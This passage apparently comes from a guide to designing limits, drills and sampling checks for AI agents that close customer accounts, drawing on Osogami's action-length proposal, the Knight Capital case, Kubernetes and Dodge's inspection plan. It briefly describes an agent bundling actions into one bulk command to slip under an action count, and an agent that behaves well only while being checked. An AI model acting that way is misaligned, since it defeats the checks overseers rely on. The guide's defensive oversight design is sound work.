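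The clerks can easily reopen five accounts a day, but only if they hear from the customers in time. About 37% of the customers will not try to sign in during the 30 days before the company deletes their data. A prompt repair costs $25 and a late one costs $105, so the average mistake costs about $54, and the year's mistakes cost about $99,000.

The problem would show up as a rise in reopened accounts. At the normal error rate of 0.1%, the clerks reopen an average of 1.5 accounts in 30 days, so the company could set an alarm at five. The missing sign-ins would trigger it after about eight days and 40 wrong closures. If ordinary mistakes are independent, the count has a 2% chance of reaching five in an ordinary month, or about one false alarm every four or five years.

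Smaller faults are harder to catch. If a fault spoiled 1% of closures, the alarm would take about 24 days to go off. Lowering the alarm threshold to three reopened accounts would make it go off about six days sooner, but would also cause a false alarm in one out of five ordinary months.

An alarm based on complaints fails when the people harmed don't complain, perhaps because they don't know what happened. The clerk's check of 30 random closures every four days would still work. If 1% of closures are wrong, each sample has a 26% chance of including a mistake, so the first mistake would turn up after about 15 days on average. Ordinary mistakes would appear in about three samples a year and need a closer look, which is little extra work for finding faults that produce no complaints.

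Some losses should stay in the total even after the time window has passed. Unlike a wrongly closed account, a deleted document can't be restored, so the company should keep a permanent count of documents lost through mistakes and review it regularly.

### Harm spread over several kinds of action

Suppose the company gives the agent two more tools, one that suspends accounts with unpaid bills and one that forces customers to reset their passwords. If each tool has its own limit of 200 actions a day, the agent can lock out 600 customers in a day. If a tenth of these actions are wrong, 60 customers lose access by mistake, three times as many as the company can accept.

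The fix is to count locked-out customers across all the agent's tools. Microsoft's account service does this by counting disabled and deleted accounts together. But the combined total is closer to its limit on ordinary days. If the three tools together normally lock out 150 customers a day, with a standard deviation of 25, the total will exceed a limit of 200 on about eight days a year even when nothing is wrong. The company can accept eight extra approvals a year, or set a higher limit if its clerks can handle more mistakes.

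This method does not work for harms in different units, such as closed accounts and wrongly refunded money. The software could instead add up the share of each limit that the agent has used. If the agent has closed 150 of 200 permitted accounts and refunded $400 of a permitted $500, the shares total 155%, which might be enough for a warning. The sum treats one closure as equivalent to $2.50 in refunds, which is too arbitrary a basis for a hard block. It would also cause false alarms after holidays, when every kind of work increases at once.

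Harm can be spread over several recipients as well. Deprez, Baesens and colleagues (2025), in *GARG-AML Against Smurfing*, explain that banks' rules often add up the payments between each pair of accounts separately, so they miss a sum that passes through many intermediaries. Their method gives an account a score based on the network of payments around it. When all the money could end up in one other account, the score is

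Score = share of intermediaries that deal with the final account − share of pairs of intermediaries that deal with each other

The score is highest, at 1, if every intermediary is connected to the same final account and none deals with another. But a parent who sends money to three children at the same university would also score 1 if the family made no other payments. An investigator can use the score to decide where to look, but not to establish that anything is wrong. Deprez and colleagues note that banks' automatic alerts already produce many false positives, which people must sort out by hand.

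For a purchasing agent, a simpler check may be enough. The company can add up payments by the supplier's bank account or owner instead of by supplier name. This will sometimes combine independent branches of one business, and a person can then approve their payments separately.

### Limiting the length of an action sequence

A designer who cannot predict how harms will combine could limit the total number of actions of all kinds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes such a limit for advanced agents, mainly to prevent human extinction and other irreversible global catastrophes.

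If developers can exclude actions that are dangerous by themselves, each remaining action is harmless under normal conditions, and a few of them together should add little risk. But nobody can be sure that thousands or millions of carefully chosen actions are safe, because the early ones may change the world so that a normally harmless action later does great damage.

Safety researchers usually define dangerous states of the world and keep the agent away from them. Osogami considers this impractical for global catastrophes, since nobody can list all the dangerous states or observe enough of the world to recognise one. An agent's actions are easier to record, so the proposed rule depends only on how many it takes. An agent may take T actions in a row without human involvement once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions have very low risk. After those T actions, it must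 stop or continue under close human supervision.

Existing rules often set thresholds based on how much computation was used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Osogami argues that such thresholds miss agents that gain much of their ability from computation after training, while they plan. A limit on actions applies regardless of how an agent gained its abilities.

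One objection to volume thresholds is that the length of a sequence of actions is a poor measure of its danger. The PocketOS deletion took one call, and the clean-up script that deleted 48,218 live files may also have taken only one. An agent that corrects spelling in 10,000 product descriptions performs a long sequence with little risk.

Osogami concedes that length is "not a direct proxy for risk" but argues that a longer sequence of actions gives an agent more possible outcomes, including more dangerous ones. That is true of what the agent could do, but it is little help in judging how likely a particular long job is to go wrong. Osogami also allows regulators to count only actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, and not the agent's internal reasoning. That would help with harmless research, but it would help with the clean-up script only if the count included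 every file the script deleted. The proposal becomes more like an ordinary volume threshold as the count better reflects actual effects.

Excluding dangerous individual actions would in principle deal with the PocketOS case, but Crane did not know that the token allowed such an action. Osogami answers that an agent is not ready for use if nobody can ensure that its individual actions are safe. This standard would rule out many agents that can run any command on a computer, so it is much stricter than a limit on length.

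It is also difficult to gather enough evidence that longer sequences are safe. Ten permitted actions can form ten million different sequences of seven, too many to test. A company could test a sample of what its agent normally does, but by the rule of three, even 3,000 safe runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.1%. That rate may be acceptable for closing accounts, but not when the feared outcome is human extinction.

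Splitting also affects Osogami's proposal. Osogami rejects limits on computation during use partly because it isn't always clear where one run ends and another begins, since an agent may save its results and use them later. The same is true of a sequence of actions. Osogami would count the actions of agents that pass work to each other as one connected graph, but has no solution for agents that happen to work towards the same result without communicating.

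Osogami proposes that an agent could count its own actions and have the limit built into its objective, so that it finishes within the limit or shuts down. Training an agent this way could encourage it to replace many small actions with one bulk command. Separate software that counts effects instead of actions would avoid both this problem and the risk that the agent loses count.

A length limit is most useful where nobody knows which harm to count. The company with the account-closing agent knows to count lockouts, so its limit of 200 should be the main safeguard. The company can still add a limit of, say, 1,000 changes of any kind in a day, in case the agent starts using a tool that nobody included in the other totals. The agent would then need approval to correct 5,000 postcodes, but such jobs are rare and a clerk can approve one quickly.

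## Testing a threshold and changing it

The company with the account-closing agents now has limits of 200 closures in any 24 hours and 2,000 in any 30 days. Both limits depend on guesses about faults, and the software that enforces them may also have faults. Before relying on the limits, the company should replay past activity through them, then cross one on purpose, then break the counter to see whether the agents still stop.

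### Replaying past activity

In a replay, the company feeds old records into the threshold software and notes when the software would have stopped the agents. Somebody first has to mark which of the proposed closures in those records were wrong.

Suppose the agents proposed more than 100 closures on 12 days last year. Ten of those days were intended jobs without a mistake. On another, the mobile app's sign-ins were missing while the agents worked through 600 accounts, so 60 closures were wrong. On the last, a clerk had given the agents a list of 150 active customers, so every closure was wrong. The replay gives:

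| Daily limit | Good days stopped | Wrong closures with the sign-ins missing | Wrong closures from the list of active customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 200 | 3 | 20 | 150 (no stop) |
| 400 | 1 | 40 | 150 (no stop) |

A limit of 200 interrupts three good jobs a year, which is tolerable, but it misses the list of 150 active customers. Lowering the limit to 100 would have saved 50 of them and caused seven more false alarms. Checking ten names before the job would have taken five minutes and almost certainly saved all 150, so the company should add that check and keep the limit at 200.

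Two faults are too few to show how often the limit would miss one. The company can create more faults by damaging copies of old records, for instance by deleting a day's sign-ins. It can then have the agents decide again using those copies, without closing anything. But a replay can't show how agents react when the software refuses a request, because no software refused any at the time.

### Crossing the limit on purpose

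A drill tests the whole approval process, from the software's count to the person who approves. The company creates 250 dummy accounts and tells all 40 agents to close them. If none of the day's allowance has been used, the software should let through exactly 200 closures and send the approver a request for the other 50. The drill should use the live system, because a test copy may have connections that the live system lacks.

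The company can then repeat the drill with one bulk request for all 250 accounts, which should close none of them, and with an approver who deliberately doesn't answer. Giving some of the dummy accounts recent payments will show whether the approver looks at the evidence.

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had a limit that would have failed such a drill. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Knight neither admitted nor denied. Knight's order router split customers' parent orders into child orders. In July 2012 a technician failed to copy new software to one of the router's eight servers. When orders for a new trading programme arrived on 1 August, that server ran old code, which kept sending child orders after filling the customer's order.

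The router made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, covering 154 stocks and more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and it had sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

The trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit. The positions reached $6.65 billion, more than 3,300 times the limit, and at an even pace would have passed it within a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but it did not display the limits, raised no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight already knew how to shut down trading automatically, since it did so for some strategies of one trading group.

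An SEC rule required brokers to block orders that would exceed a preset capital threshold, and Knight had reviewed its controls when the rule came in. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, which was unlikely to reveal a missing one. A test order that took the account over $2 million would probably have revealed the gap at once. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

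Staff also had chances to prevent or reduce the loss. Knight's systems sent them 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the 45 minutes, technicians removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, so those servers ran the old code too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. A drill should therefore include a person switching off all the agents by hand.

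Drills can cause losses too. In October 2011 Knight tested its disaster recovery over a weekend, and on Monday morning one desk was still using the test data to quote prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. After its own drill, the company should delete the dummy accounts and correct the running total before the agents return to work.

### Breaking the counter

The old code at Knight once kept a running total of the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using the code in 2003, moved the counting function to another part of the program in 2005, and did not retest the old code afterwards. When the code ran again in 2012, it no longer had the count and did not stop when orders were complete, although another part of Knight's systems had recorded that they were.

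The company should cause such failures deliberately:

| Failure | How to cause it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The counter does not answer | Disconnect it | The agents close nothing |
| The counter restarts | Restart it at a total of 150 | The total is still 150 |
| The counter falls behind | Delay its replies by a minute | Each closure waits for its reservation |
| The counter sticks | Freeze it at 100 | A separate count reveals the mismatch and stops the agents |

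A programmer may have let closures through when the counter doesn't respond, so that a technical fault doesn't delay work. That is the wrong choice for dormant accounts, because closing them can wait.

A stuck counter is harder to notice because it still responds to every request and always shows room for more. The software can catch it by checking the counter's total every five seconds against the number of closed accounts in the customer database. Even at the clean-up's speed, the agents can close only about 14 accounts between checks.

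### How thresholds go out of date

A limit that passes every test can still become unsuitable as the work changes. Suppose the agents' average of 50 closures a day grows by 5% a month, and the standard deviation stays at a fifth of the average. After about six months the average passes 67 a day, and the 30-day limit of 2,000 begins to interrupt ordinary work. The daily limit of 200 causes almost no false alarms for a year and a half, but after two years the average is 161 and about one ordinary day in nine exceeds the limit. The company should compare ordinary totals with the limits every month to see whether they are getting closer.

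Growth alone does not justify a higher limit. If the business has tripled but the number of clerks has stayed the same, the company can still accept only 20 wrong closures, so it needs more approvals or more clerks.

A limit that is too high gives no warning, because it never stops anything. Merrill Lynch limited orders for one stock to 5 million shares, though only about 79,000 shares of it traded each day, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016). Some of its other limits were as high as 25 million shares, and Merrill cut those to 50,000 after the investigation began. By then its orders had disrupted the market at least 15 times. A limit on a total can be useless for the same reason as these limits on single orders. A wide gap between the limit and the largest legitimate job of the past year is a sign that the limit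 is too high.

Senior managers of Merrill's business units had chosen many of the thresholds, according to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that FINRA, which oversees US brokers, still finds firms that set unreasonable capital and credit thresholds and don't document their justification. The justification for the account-closing agents' threshold can be written in one line, as the number of mistakes tolerated (20) divided by the share of closures a fault spoils (10%), so that later readers can check whether either number has changed.

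A new model or tool can make either the count or the assumed fault wrong. If a new tool also closes each customer's linked accounts, 200 recorded closures may lock out 500 people. A growing gap between the running total and the number of customers who have lost access would be a sign of this. A new model may misjudge different customers from the old one, which could cause a sudden change in how many accounts it closes or how many the clerks reopen. The company should repeat the replay, the drill and the counter tests after every change of model or tool.

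Repeated false alarms tempt staff to weaken the limit. If they raise it by a quarter after each one, it goes from 200 to 488 after four, and the missing app sign-ins could then cause 49 wrong closures. Staff may also switch the protection off for one large job, as Microsoft's administrators can, and forget to turn it back on. The signs of weakening are increases without a recorded reason, approvals that take only seconds, and long periods with the protection off.

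An exception to the limit should cover one job and expire automatically, as an approval does. Anyone should be able to lower the limit or stop the agents. Raising the limit should require an independent approver, as a large job does, and a replay of past actions to show what the new limit would have let through.

### A limit expressed as a share of the whole

Kubernetes, software that runs programs on a group of machines called nodes, has a limit that adjusts to the size of the group. When a node stops responding, Kubernetes marks it as unhealthy and, by default, starts to evict its programs five minutes later so that they can run elsewhere. This makes sense for one broken machine. But if most machines seem to fail at once, they may be working fine, and the problem may be their connection to the controller, the part of Kubernetes that monitors them.

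The rule in Kubernetes' *Nodes* therefore depends on the share of unhealthy nodes in each zone, a group of machines that can fail separately from the others:

| Unhealthy nodes | Default eviction rate |
|---|---|
| Less than 55% of a zone | One node every 10 seconds |
| At least 55% of a zone with more than 50 nodes | One node every 100 seconds |
| At least 55% of a zone with 50 nodes or fewer | None |
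| A whole zone, while others have healthy nodes | One node every 10 seconds |
| Every node in every zone | None |

Kubernetes' *kube-controller-manager*, updated in April 2026 for version 1.36, lists the same default rates and adds that a zone needs at least three unhealthy nodes before the slower rate applies. In a zone of 100 nodes, evicting 54 takes nine minutes, but evicting 55 takes an hour and a half. The slower rate gives an operator time to find the fault. When one whole zone fails, Kubernetes keeps the normal rate because companies use several zones so that work can move to the others.

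The account-closing agents could use a similar rule. Suppose they examine 1,000 accounts a day to find the 50 they close. If the entire sign-in record fails to load, nearly every account looks dormant. Software that stops the agents when more than half of the last 20 accounts look dormant would stop them after about ten wrong closures, whereas the daily limit would allow 200. Because only 5% of accounts normally look dormant, a false alarm would be extremely unlikely, and the rule would need no adjustment as the number of accounts grew. The rule would probably not catch the missing app sign-ins, which change that percentage much less. It also can't work during the clean-up, when most accounts on the list should look dormant.

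### Checking less after a good record

If the agents keep doing well, the company will want to spend less time checking them. Harold Dodge, a pioneer of statistical quality control, published a plan for this in 1943, designed for production lines. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes its steps:

1. Inspect every item until i items in a row are good.
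2. Then inspect only a fraction f of the items, without bias in which ones.
3. When an inspected item is bad, return to step 1.

To apply the plan, a clerk would check closures before the software carries them out and reject the wrong ones. With i = 100, f = 10% and 50 closures a day, the clerk would check every closure for at least two days, which takes 25 minutes a day, and then about five a day, which takes two and a half minutes.

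Suppose each closure is wrong with the same probability p, independently of the others, and let q = 1 − p. Then:

Average closures during full checking: u = (1 − q^i) / (p × q^i)

Average closures during sampling: v = 1 / (fp)

Share checked: F = (u + fv) / (u + v) = f / (f + (1 − f)q^i)

Share that is wrong and goes through: p(1 − F)

The formula for v follows from the fact that, during sampling, each closure has a chance fp of being both wrong and checked. With the chosen values, the plan gives:

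| Error rate | Closures during full checking | Closures during sampling | Share checked | Mistakes that go through, per 10,000 closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 105 | 10,000 | 11% | 9 |
| 1% | 173 | 1,000 | 23% | 77 |
| 2% | 327 | 500 | 46% | 109 |
| 5% | 3,358 | 200 | 95% | 25 |
| 10% | about 376,000 | 100 | almost 100% | fewer than 1 |

The most mistakes go through when the error rate is about 2%. At lower rates there are fewer mistakes to miss, and at higher rates the clerk checks a larger share of the closures. Under these assumptions, the long-run average of mistakes that go through never exceeds about 1.1% of closures, and people can rely on that limit without knowing the error rate.

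At an error rate of 10%, full checking would last about 20 years. Hryniewicz describes a US military standard that limits the length of full inspection, after which inspection stops until somebody corrects the cause. The company could stop the agents if the clerk has checked 300 closures without finding 100 good ones in a row.

Sampling is worth paying for only because the error rate can change. If the rate is stable, the cheapest policy is to check either everything or nothing, depending on whether the rate is above a break-even point:

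Break-even error rate = c / (s − r)

Here c is the cost of one check, s is the cost of a mistake that goes through, and r is the cost of correcting a mistake that is caught. Suppose a check costs $0.25, an average mistake costs $54, as in the earlier estimate, and rejecting a wrong closure costs nothing. The break-even mistake rate is then about 0.5%. If the rate stays at 0.1%, checking wastes the clerk's time, and if it stays at 1%, the clerk should check every closure. The five daily checks are meant to detect a change between those two rates.

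### What a good record leaves out

Dodge's calculation assumes what statisticians call control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959), in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as a constant probability of a defect, with every item independent of the others. A shared fault breaks both conditions. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without them, though a different one. It is

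Worst average share of mistakes = (1 − f) / (1 + if)

For the clerk's plan this is 0.9 / 11 = 8.2%, more than seven times the earlier figure. The rate gets that high only if the agents make no mistakes while the clerk checks everything, then get every closure wrong once the clerk starts sampling. Each cycle would then have 100 good closures followed by an average of ten bad ones. The clerk would catch only the last bad one, so on average nine in every 110 closures would go through wrong. Hryniewicz notes that critics consider this unrealistic because it requires an "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector. But an agent that could tell when someone was checking its work might come closer to this pattern than a production line would.

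A sudden fault is a more ordinary danger. If the app's sign-ins go missing during sampling, the clerk catches the first wrong closure after 1 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 100 closures on average, when nine other wrong closures have already gone through. Those 100 closures take two days in everyday work but only 36 seconds at the clean-up's speed, and the clerk needs five minutes to check the ten sampled accounts. The agents would therefore have to wait for the checks, and the limit of 200 has to stay in force in case they don't.

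A good record is also weak evidence about rare faults, because the 100 correct closures that end full checking may cover only two days. The record can justify checking less, but a higher daily limit needs a different reason, such as a smaller worst fault or cheaper repairs. For example, suppose the company adds a comparison with payment records that reliably catches the missing sign-ins. The worst fault left on its list is then the lost rule about open orders, at 5%, so the limit can rise to 20 / 0.05 = 400.

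When the company switches to a new model version, the old record no longer applies. *MIL-STD-1916*, a US military inspection standard copied by Integrated Publishing, allows sampling to begin only when all units have the same configuration and come from stable conditions. Full inspection resumes if either condition fails, production stops for more than three operating days, or the inspector finds a defect. By the same logic, when the model, its instructions or its tools change, the clerk should go back to checking every closure until 100 in a row are right.

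The standard also requires enough staff to return to full inspection at any time, according to Integrated Publishing. The company has enough staff for this on ordinary days but not during the clean-up. If an inspector finds a critical defect during sampling, they must recheck everything since the last good unit. For the account-closing agents, that would usually mean rechecking about ten closures.
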